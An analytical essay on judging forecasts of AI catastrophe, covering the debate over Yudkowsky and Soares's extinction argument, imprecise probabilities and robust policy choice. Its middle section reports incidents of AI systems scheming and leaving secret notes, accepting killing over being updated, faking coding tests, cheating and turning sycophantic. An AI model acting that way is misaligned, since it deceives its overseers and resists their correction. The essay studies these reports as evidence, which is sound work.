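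The biggest difference is that everyone knows Stockfish's goal is to win, while Yudkowsky and Soares believe the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict". Unlike a forecast that Stockfish will win, their forecast of extinction therefore needs the premise that almost anything a superintelligence might want would lead to people's deaths.

A passenger in a stranger's car who has no idea where it is going can reasonably bet that it isn't going to the airport, which is one place among thousands. That bet would be foolish if she had got in at a taxi rank with a suitcase and told the driver when her flight leaves. Developers give an AI its instructions mainly by training it, so much of the disagreement is about how reliably training determines which goals the AI will have.

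In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith questions the book's premise that an AI's motives would be alien. Today's AI systems first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they plausibly acquire human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness early on. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar point that even if an AI had a good concept of goodness, nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue that concept and not others.

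### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known case against this kind of forecast. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work, so they have a financial interest in the debate. When readers raised this, Barnett replied that he had argued for the same views for years before he planned to start a company.

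They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. But they think predictions are credible only if they follow from a theory that has evidence behind it. They call a theory about today's training methods "functionally unfalsifiable" if it implies nothing testable about systems that come before superintelligence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly through parables and analogies, and that the chapter on why AI would have alien motives contains almost no empirical research.

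The closest thing to evidence that they found was in the supplement, on the page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. Yudkowsky and Soares reason there that a truly helpful AI and one with strange drives would behave alike in ordinary use, so we have to look at unusual cases. They list six:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, an AI system from the company Anthropic, schemed, attempted to write self-spreading malware and left itself secret notes. Anthropic reported that the final version behaved this way only rarely.
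- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, nine of ten AI systems showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks by faking the tests.
- Grok, from xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Conversations with chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

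Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an "alien drives" theory predicts the behaviors on this list, unlike the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human, since people flatter, cheat and blackmail, and Hitler was a real person. They conclude that a theory of "human drives" fits the list better, and add that most conversations with chatbots contain no such behavior.

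Both sides may be partly right, because they are comparing the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose such a list had a probability of 0.6 under alien drives, 0.6 under human drives and 0.1 if niceness is easy. The list would then favor the alien theory over easy niceness by 6 to 1, but wouldn't favor it over human drives.

Other behaviour might distinguish the alien theory from the human one. The supplement reports that conversations between AI systems can turn into strange gibberish, that GPT-5 writes terrible prose which other AI systems judge delightful, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them. These examples fit the alien theory better, but both sides interpreted them after the fact. It would be fairer to ask each side to predict how many of next year's incidents will look human, and then have people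 who know neither theory sort the incidents.

### Replies to the charge

The blogger S.K.'s post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers that essay almost paragraph by paragraph. One of S.K.'s examples of an alien drive is the hard-to-explain obsession with spirals that appeared in GPT-4o and some versions of Claude. S.K. also thinks "MechaHitler" was less human than it looks. The instructions that allegedly caused it only told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler.

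S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, since preventing people from joining in genocide has not been easy either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues agreed, calling alien preferences a red herring because a single superintelligent human could be disastrous too. Another commenter objected that this is a different argument from the book's. It is, and anyone who adopts it has to support it separately, since evidence about alien motives, for example, would no longer help.

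Harmless behaviour is harder to interpret. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers repeatedly trained these systems to sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence about what drives them. They warn in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI which acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. Barnett and colleagues say one could use the same reasoning against anybody, such as a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office and might be generous or planning to poison everyone.

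Cookies are likely on either hypothesis, so they hardly change the odds. We trust the colleague because we already know that very few people poison their colleagues. We have no comparable record for minds that developers create by training, so the cookie example doesn't settle the disagreement about prior odds. If a friendly conversation has a probability of 0.98 when an AI has alien drives and 0.99 when it is truly nice, the conversation favors niceness by a factor of only 1.01. Even millions of conversations don't make niceness certain, because they are far from independent.

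But this defence commits Yudkowsky and Soares to counting good behaviour in unusual cases as evidence against strange drives, since those are the cases where they expect such drives to appear. In the invented figures, the list of bad behaviour had a probability of 0.6 under the alien theory and 0.1 under easy niceness. If no such behaviour had turned up, the odds for the alien theory would have been multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. One reader of the essay suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would have been just as worried without any of the examples. If so, the examples don't support their theory.

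S.K. gives a different reason to expect no plots yet, which is that no current AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying them. This is consistent with the theory, but the theory then makes no prediction about plots by today's systems, so the absence of plots can't help decide the matter.

Several forum readers thought Barnett and colleagues were wrong to insist on experiments at all, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, and a logical argument can give people good reason to worry before then. That is true, and engineers rely on such arguments when they calculate, without building a bridge, that it would fall. But their calculations use laws of mechanics that many other bridges have confirmed, and Yudkowsky and Soares have nothing as well tested to reason from.

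Another comment on the forum addressed the praise that some people give Yudkowsky's institute for correctly predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in the way developers reward them. The commenter cited a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They rewarded it for moving toward the target but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Researchers had known about the problem before the institute existed, and most of them would have expected it to recur. By Popper's standard this was not a risky prediction, so its success is weak evidence for the institute's wider theory.

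### When a true theory would look untestable

Vojta Kovarik, who writes about AI risk, asked for examples of theories that we now know are true but that would have looked both false and untestable to people in a different situation. He wanted cases where neither experiment nor formal analysis would have been practical, which he thinks may be true of extinction from AI today.

His best example was a group of people who have spent their lives in an underground bunker and know nothing of the outside world. They notice that things fall down. Newton's theory that all objects attract one another would seem stranger and more complicated to them than that, since no two objects in the bunker visibly attract each other. It would also imply nothing they could realistically check. A reader offered a case from cosmology. In about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have faded from view, and any astronomers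 alive then will have no way to discover that billions of galaxies like their own exist.

These examples show that an untestable theory can be true. Another participant noted that if a claim is untestable, so is its denial, and untestability can't be evidence against both. Kovarik still thought it was often sensible to distrust untestable claims, as a defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking.

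But his examples don't show that anyone in the bunker would be right to feel sure of Newton's theory. We know it is true because we have seen the planets. The bunker's residents could invent countless other untestable theories, nearly all false, and would have no evidence favoring Newton's. One of Kovarik's readers suggested distrusting untestable claims when somebody makes them with high confidence, and Kovarik agreed. That description fits a forecast of near-certain extinction better than a forecast of a 10% chance.

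The bunker example also has an instructive flaw. As a reader pointed out, the residents could have tested Newton's theory indoors but hadn't thought to. They could repeat Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment, which measured the faint attraction between lead balls. So before anyone excuses a theory of AI risk because nobody can test it yet, its supporters should look hard for a similar experiment.

### What such a model should provide

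A person who forecasts the outcome but not the path should first give a mechanism that leads to the same outcome from many starting points. For the driver and the thermostat, that mechanism is error correction. If a forecast of extinction depends on one particular sequence of events, it can't be as certain as the airport example, because the sequence could break at any point.

The mechanism depends on several premises, all of which must hold. Roughly, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI to acquire goals its developers didn't intend, to become able to overpower humanity, and to want things incompatible with human survival. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 73%. To reach 95% overall, each would have to be about 98% likely. There may be many paths from the premises to the outcome, but that doesn't make the premises more certain.

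Critics dispute the first of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could act only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They compare training to raising a child in a society that considers lending at interest immoral, where the child will very probably come to think so too. A forum reader answered that developers may adjust every connection, but they do it by a simple rule, toward targets chosen partly by trial and error, so their control is much cruder than it sounds.

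The holder should also name similar cases whose endings we know. People who fear AI point to evolution and to how *Homo sapiens* came to dominate other species. Their critics point to cars, aircraft and electricity, which engineers made safer by trying them out and fixing the faults. Both sides can pick cases that suit them, so a fair comparison requires deciding what counts as similar before looking at how each case ended. Even then, a few cases can't justify near certainty. By the reasoning used earlier for an unfamiliar coin, three cases with the same ending would make the next one 80% likely to end that way, and it would take 98 such cases to reach 99%.

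Finally, a good outcome model should make some forecasts that people can check early. The chess spectator can't predict Stockfish's moves, but she can predict that it will have the better position by move 20, just as the passenger can predict that the car will get closer to the airport. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist human control in some circumstances but not others. Microsoft is in a similar position today, since nobody can simply switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. If they are right, people should be able to see during that period which outcome is becoming more likely.

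Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive test to come after that, when an AI first becomes able to kill everyone and developers have only one try. They compare today's systems to young dragons, which will be just as deadly once mature, however slowly they grow. They also warn that lessons from current AI may not apply to superintelligence. But their theory of strange drives is about today's training methods, so it should imply something about the systems those methods produce before then.

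Suppose developers train an AI to give up an unwanted goal and then test it in unfamiliar situations. To use invented figures, a proponent of the alien theory gives a 70% chance that the goal will return in most such experiments by 2028, and a critic gives 20%. If the goal does return in most of them, the result favors the alien theory by 3.5 to 1. If not, it favors the critic by about 2.7 to 1. Critics should accept such tests of their own claims too. Barnett and colleagues wrote that AI had become dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The frequent cheating that METR later found in GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence against steady improvement, although it involves only one system and one kind of misbehavior.

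A forecaster may still insist that nothing we could observe before superintelligence bears on her forecast. She may be right about the outcome, just as someone living in a bunker could guess Newton's theory correctly. But then incidents such as blackmail and "MechaHitler" can't support her forecast either, and she can't be more confident than her mechanism and past cases justify.

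## Judging models that refuse a single probability

Some people refuse to put a single probability on an AI catastrophe because they think the evidence doesn't support one, but they may still give a range, such as 1% to 40%. Philosophers represent this kind of belief with a credal set, a set of probability distributions among which the holder declines to choose. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, here 1%, and its upper probability is the highest, here 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion.

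Holding a credal set is different from using a wide model. The even model gives "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress exactly one third each, whereas someone with a credal set might give each of them anything from 10% to 60%. She would call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one defensible distribution. That may be true, but it is also convenient for her, because a wide enough range fits any result.

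### The case for a range

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against ranges but contains one of the best examples in their favor. A stranger pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and nothing about the situation suggests equal chances. An answer of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%, and a faster computer wouldn't help us choose. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who thinks that imprecise beliefs are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

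Joyce separates the balance of evidence from its weight. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, the evidence is balanced and there is a lot of it, whereas the evidence about a coin nobody has tossed is balanced only because there is none. A single probability would be 50% for both coins, but a credal set can give exactly 50% for the first and 0 to 100% for the second.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how people revise their forecasts. One more head barely changes the forecast for the first coin but changes the forecast for an unfamiliar coin a lot. This is a good answer if we want to know what someone believes, but it doesn't explain the way many people bet. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than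 on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. A credal set allows both, with red at one third and blue anywhere from zero to two thirds. But people may also choose this way because they suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged the mix of blue and yellow.

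A more technical argument is that nobody can express complete ignorance about a quantity with one probability distribution. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, points out that if someone spreads her probability evenly over a quantity, she has spread it unevenly over the inverse of that quantity. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling time of some AI capability is between 2 and 12 months. If she spreads her probability evenly over that range, she gives a 50% chance to a doubling time below 7 months. The same range can be written as one to six doublings a year. If she spreads her probability evenly over that rate instead, the chance of a doubling time below 7 months is 86%. Her evidence is the same either way, so she has some reason to answer "50% to 86%".

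Ranges can also follow from precise beliefs. Someone might think there is an 80% chance of a serious break-in by AI agents and an 80% chance of agents resisting shutdown, but have no idea how the two events are related. The chance that both happen could then be anything from 60% to 80%. To give a single number, they would have to make up a connection between the events or assume there is none.

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how to do good under uncertainty, applied this reasoning to people who want to choose the actions with the best consequences for everyone. *Cluelessness* summarises the argument. Our actions have many possible consequences that we haven't thought of, and we understand the rest only coarsely. The expected values of two actions are therefore often too imprecise to rank, and we shouldn't force a ranking by naming a "best guess". DiGiovanni concludes that we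 aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of their consequences for everyone.

DiGiovanni's argument covers all the consequences of an action, however distant, so it is a much weaker excuse for refusing to forecast next year's AI incidents. He allows comparisons when people understand the mechanism well and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. Someone who cites him to avoid a question about 2027 would have to explain why answering it is as hard as estimating the value of the whole future.

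### Extinction probabilities in government policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to companies using forecasts of extinction.

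They think a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. She can rely on similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Finally, she can appeal to her judgement and track record, but then readers have to decide whether success on other questions carries over to this one.

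Data on the harm AI has already done would not fill the gap. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But such a trend would describe current systems, while the worry is about future ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would get the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. However, they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, a rough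 calculation suggests that about 100,000 should be enough for the log score, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. So the habit is detectable in principle, though nobody has a thousand independent questions about rare AI disasters.

A better argument for refusing to give a single probability is that a single number leaves out the range of estimates a forecaster finds plausible. Suppose a forecaster finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible. Under the usual scoring rules, she should report the average, about 5%. A minister who hears only "5%" won't learn that she finds 0.01% as plausible as 10%.

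Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and argues that no observation can correct such an estimate. If someone gives extinction a 30% chance and AI goes well, she can point to the other 70%. The same is true of any single forecast, and the essay attributes the problem to the lack of comparable cases to judge her by. It also cites the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The essay recommends that researchers make claims that could be proved wrong, such as that a particular kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour.

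Hickman, who works at Metaculus and so has a stake in forecasting, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She says that probabilities let people track who consistently predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, because they support forecasts of AI milestones. They disagree with her about whether success at forecasting milestones is informative enough about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between accuracy and views on risk, which suggests that so far such success is weak evidence.

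A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know what would increase it. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

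Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. The chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth might be almost zero because people would deflect it, but they would still need to prepare to do so. Similarly, a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe could be the risk with strong safeguards or without them. A forecaster who gives only the overall risk, whether as a number or a range, leaves out the effect of the policy, which is what a minister most needs to know.

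### Elga's bets

Elga agrees that a range seems natural for the stranger's bag but thinks that a perfectly rational person would never have one. His argument uses two bets on some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Someone offers you bet A and then, immediately after, bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the weather in between. If you accept both, you gain $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to reject both. A person with a single probability for rain never rejects both, because she accepts A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

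If your probability ranges from 10% to 80%, A's expected value runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Each bet therefore seems optional. But if you may reject either one, it seems you may reject both and give up a guaranteed $5.

Elga considers several ways to defend using a range of probabilities. You could bet as though your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is just as arbitrary as the single probability you wanted to avoid. You could narrow your range after rejecting A, but rejecting a bet gives you no evidence about the weather. You could plan to accept B if you reject A, or count rejecting both as irrational. Elga replies that B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not you were offered A, so if you care only about money, A should make no difference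 when you decide on B.

Chandler and others have replied to Elga that some decision rules for ranges of probabilities do forbid rejecting both bets. For instance, someone who judged every bet by its highest expected value would accept both, though she would also accept many reckless bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged the point in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that his assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Moss even counts choices over time as evidence for imprecise beliefs, because our intuitions about such choices are more complicated than Elga assumes.

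Elga's example does show that someone who uses a range of probabilities should evaluate her choices together. If a government considers one programme that helps only if AI advances slowly and another that helps only if it advances quickly, it could reject each as too uncertain, even though adopting both would be sure to help. It could avoid this mistake by evaluating the two programmes together, without deciding how likely rapid progress is.

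As Elga points out, his conclusion that each forecaster should have a single probability doesn't imply that forecasters with the same evidence should all have the same one. A linkpost to his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, from July 2026, cites his conclusion as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's argument, but Elga leaves open whether only one probability is rational for any given body of evidence. So even if he is right, his argument doesn't rule out that one forecaster could reasonably give extinction 2% and another 60%, which would leave a government without a number that everyone should accept.

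### Ranges that learn and ranges that don't

The statistician Peter Walley called a probability vacuous if it ranges from 0 to 1. A model that is vacuous about every uncertain result before any evidence comes in may be an honest description of ignorance. The test is whether it stays vacuous once there is evidence.

Evidence can't narrow a model's range of probabilities if its credal set includes every possible prior, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose an observation favors one theory of AI over its only rival by 1,000 to 1. Someone who gave the theory a 50% chance beforehand should now give it 99.9%. Someone who started at 1% should now be at 91%, but someone who started at one in a million should still be at only 0.1%. The set also contains priors even closer to 0, so the theory's probability still ranges from 0 to 1. Stronger evidence doesn't help, because every answer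 can still be reached from some prior.

Walley thought completely vacuous probabilities were trivial models of a trivial state of mind, and that nobody should expect them to be useful in practice. But he noted that a *nearly* vacuous prior can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, describes a model of this kind, the imprecise Dirichlet model. Suppose we have seen m successes in n trials. The probability of a success on the next trial is then

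lower: m / (n + s)    upper: (m + s) / (n + s)

where s is a fixed number that controls how fast the model learns. With s = 2, the default in CRAN's *Package 'imprecise101'*, a piece of statistical software, it is as if there had been two extra trials whose results nobody knows. For the lower probability we count both as failures, and for the upper we count both as successes. Before any trials the range is 0/2 to 2/2, or 0 to 1. After 8 successes in 10 trials it is 8/12 to 10/12, or 0.67 to 0.83. After 80 in 100 it is 0.78 to 0.80.

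| | Before any trials | After 8 successes in 10 | After 80 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prior allowed | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Walley's model, s = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.80 |

The two rows start out the same but have different content because Walley's model limits the weight of each prior. Every prior in his set counts for only two trials' worth of evidence, so ten real trials outweigh it. The lesson of the unfamiliar coin therefore applies even to someone who won't give a probability for the first toss. She can honestly start with no forecast, as long as she says how she will learn from the results.

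Another advantage of Walley's model for people who forecast AI is that its range doesn't depend on how they divide up the possible outcomes. In one of his examples, someone has drawn six marbles from a bag, and one was red. If we start by treating every mix of "red" and "not red" as equally likely, the chance that the next marble is red is 2/8, or 25%. If we distinguish red, blue and other colours, and treat every mix of those three as equally likely, it falls to 2/9, or 22%. Walley's range is 12.5% to 37.5% in both cases. Dividing up AI scenarios differently can also change their probabilities. The even model gives "rapid progress" a third, but if its author had split "rapid" into two scenarios and given each of the four scenarios an equal share, rapid progress would have got a half.

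The model has limits. The holder has to choose s, and she should do so before the results come in. If she chose s = 1,000, her range would still be 0.01 to 0.998 after 8 successes in 10 trials. The trials must also be similar enough that their order doesn't matter, which may be true of repeated tests of one AI agent but not of successive years of AI development. And the range can't narrow for an event with no trials, so for extinction by a superintelligence it would still be 0 to 1.

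Philosophers disagree about how serious belief inertia is. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it is a general problem for people who admit every prior compatible with their evidence. Susanna Rinard concludes that a completely vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of credal sets avoids the problem. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds the worry that a person's final belief could depend on whether she thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence. That would be awkward in AI, where people often think of new dangers after an incident.

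A new result can sometimes widen a range of probabilities for good reasons, so we shouldn't require every range to narrow with every result. Suppose we have no idea whether an AI agent sabotages its users' work. Its developer tosses a fair coin out of sight, then publishes the truth if it lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. Before publication, the chance of heads is exactly 50%. The developer then publishes "it sabotages". If the agent does sabotage, the coin must have landed heads, and if it doesn't, tails. The chance of heads now equals the chance that the agent sabotages, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". Someone can defend a widening range if she can explain it like this, but not if it widens only when a result goes against her.

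### What becomes of the Occam penalty

The more probability a single distribution gives to results that don't occur, the lower its likelihood. A credal set contains several distributions, each with its own likelihood, so its Bayes factor against a rival is an interval. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% to 70% chance that a developer will report a break-in by its agent next year, while a rival says 20%. If a developer reports one, the Bayes factor in her favor is between 0.4/0.2 and 0.7/0.2, or 2 to 3.5. If nobody does, it is between 0.3/0.8 and 0.6/0.8, or about 0.38 to 0.75. The evidence favors her in the first case and her rival in the second, whichever member of her set we use.

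If the rival had said 50%, a report would give a factor of 0.8 to 1.4 and no report would give a factor of 0.6 to 1.2, so neither result would clearly favor either side. On a yes-or-no question, the evidence clearly favors one side only if the rival's probability lies outside the holder's range. A wider range reduces the support the holder can claim, because she can claim only the lower end of the interval of factors. Similarly, her critics should use only the upper end against her.

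The holder must also use the same members of the set for every question. Suppose each member gives a single probability, between 40% and 70%, to all ten questions in a series, and seven turn out "yes" and three "no". The member that gives 70% fits the whole series best. If she instead claimed 70% for every "yes" and 40% for every "no", a forecast no member made, each "no" would get a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.3, inflating her likelihood by a factor of (0.6/0.3)³, or 8.

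Walley's model shows the disadvantage of starting out vacuous. After a particular sequence of ten trials with eight successes, the Bayes factor for his model against a fair coin ranges from 0 to about 2.7. The evidence can't count in the model's favor, because some priors in its set gave the first success almost no chance. The ten trials do narrow the model's predictions, though. On the eleventh trial, a success would favor it over the fair coin by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, and a failure would give a factor of 0.33 to 0.67.

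### Scoring a range

The log and Brier scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster with a single probability gets her best expected score only by reporting it honestly. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities.

On the Brier score, someone who says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose we also give a fixed penalty for the range 20% to 80%. If it is 0.3, nobody should report the range, because saying 50% is sure to get a smaller penalty. If it is 0.2, someone who believes 50% would do better to report the range. If it is exactly 0.25, nobody has a reason to choose one over the other. Setting different penalties for "yes" and "no" doesn't solve the problem. Any pair of penalties either matches the pair for some single probability, is worse than it, or gives someone who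 believes a single probability a reason to report the range instead.

In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a slightly more general version of this theorem against Joyce, who had argued that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth, and that they should often be imprecise. They conclude that these two positions are incompatible. Someone who prefers ranges could respond that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, but would then have to say what else does.

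We can still find out someone's range by asking for two prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens. The most she would pay for the ticket is her lower probability, and the least she would sell it for is her upper probability. To discourage bluffing, we can draw one price at random for buying and another for selling, and make her trade whenever she said she would accept the price. If her range is 20% to 80% and she accepts only trades that are favorable under every probability in it, she should report 20 cents and 80 cents.

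But reporting her range honestly costs her money. With prices drawn evenly between $0 and $1, she gains 16 cents on average whether or not the event happens, while someone who reports 50 cents for both prices gains 25. She gives up a certain 9 cents on average by judging each trade separately, which is Elga's objection again. The two-price method therefore reveals a cautious person's range but gives her no reason to have one.

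A range can also fail a check against observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 60% to 80% chance each and only 45 happen, her range was almost certainly wrong, because even if each event had a 60% chance, the probability of 45 or fewer happening would be below 1%. A range of 0% to 100% always passes this check. Readers therefore have to weigh how wide a range is against how often it is right, and the theorem implies that no strictly proper score can do this for them.

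### Acting without a single probability

People often have to act before anyone can narrow the range. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts simulate how each of several possible policies would perform in hundreds or thousands of different futures, without first agreeing on how probable those futures are. They then look for the conditions under which a policy fails and try to improve it, for example by adding a step that takes effect only if a warning sign appears. Analysts can compare policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any of the policies achieves there. They may prefer the policy whose largest regret is smallest. They still need judgement to choose the futures and the policies, and if they leave out the worst future,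 a policy that would fail in it can look robust.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, is a good case for these tests. Its forecast is that AI progress to 2030 could range from a plateau to rapid acceleration. Read strictly, the forecast rules out almost no outcome. If the probabilities of a plateau, steady progress and rapid acceleration can each be anything from 0 to 1, the forecast is vacuous about the pace of AI, and nothing that happens before 2030 can be evidence for or against it.

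A more generous reading is that "could" means at least 5%. Then none of the three outcomes can have more than 90%, because the other two need at least 10% between them. The report would contradict forecasters who are 95% sure of a plateau or 95% sure of rapid acceleration, even though it would exclude almost no events. If rapid acceleration occurred, the Bayes factor for the report against the even model would be anywhere from 0.15 to 2.7, so that outcome could not be presented as a success for the report.

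A vacuous forecast isn't necessarily a fault, because it is better than a precise one that nobody can justify, and a report that summarises many experts' views may have to include all of them. But the report's authors could say what would narrow the range. They would first have to define a plateau, perhaps as a half-year in which AI's scores on a fixed set of tests rose less than half as much as their average half-yearly rise over the previous two years. After six half-years without a plateau, Walley's model with s = 2 would give the next half-year a 0 to 25% chance of being one. However, a shortage of electricity or training data could end years of steady growth, so the authors should also name early signs of such shortages. They could then commit to a date, such as the publication of the 2028 edition, by which they expect to lower the upper probability of at least one scenario.

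The range can already inform some decisions. The table gives invented values for three policies in each of the three futures, with higher values being better.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Rapid acceleration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 10 | 4 | −30 | 35 |
| Monitor AI, with powers to intervene | 8 | 7 | −3 | 8 |
| Impose strict limits now | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Monitoring has the smallest worst-case regret, so a government that accepts only the report's range would have some reason to choose it. The government can also work out which probabilities would change its choice. Strict limits do better than monitoring if the probability of rapid acceleration is above 50%, and never do if it is below a third. Between those two values, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided between a plateau and steady progress.

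Monitoring is the best of the three policies whether the chance of rapid acceleration is 10% or 30%, so a government that can't decide between those figures doesn't need to. If its estimate ranges from 20% to 60%, the uncertainty affects the choice, and the government should pay for research that would show which side of the threshold the true figure is on.

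## Detecting content that changes after the result

Once the result is known, someone with an evasive model claims the likelihood given by whichever version of the model fits it. A reader therefore has to compare what that person said before the result with what they say now.

### Four signs and how to check them

The clearest sign that a model's content has changed is a prediction that appears only after the result. Someone who says "my model always implied this" may be right, since few people write down everything their models imply. A reader can check this by giving her last statement from before the result to someone who hasn't heard the news and asking what it predicts. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and her earlier essay warned of "serious incidents". The other person might guess anything from a chatbot scandal to a power cut. She deserves credit for predicting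 a serious incident, but not a break-in.

Someone who holds a risk model may also count its successes and excuse its failures. The remedy is to grade every claim in one complete document. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky later said he had come off better. Readers argued about this in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous Jotto999. Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models proved him wrong. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall, but thought Yudkowsky's picture of a small group taking over the world had aged badly, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. If a person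 mentions only one of these claims, the choice of claim determines who appears to have won.

Critics can be selective too. In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk, published a list of Yudkowsky's failed predictions and described them as "cherry-picked". He later wrote that he should have explained how he chose them. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and used the examples that came to mind. Such a list can show that Yudkowsky made large mistakes, but not how often he made them.

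Someone who accepts a failure is easy to recognise. In the discussion of the 2008 debate, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, guessed that teams of about ten people would keep pushing AI forward. Ten months later, another reader pointed out that OpenAI had listed almost 300 contributors to GPT-4. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence". He had also expected large teams to contribute and could have used this as an excuse, but he said he had become less confident.

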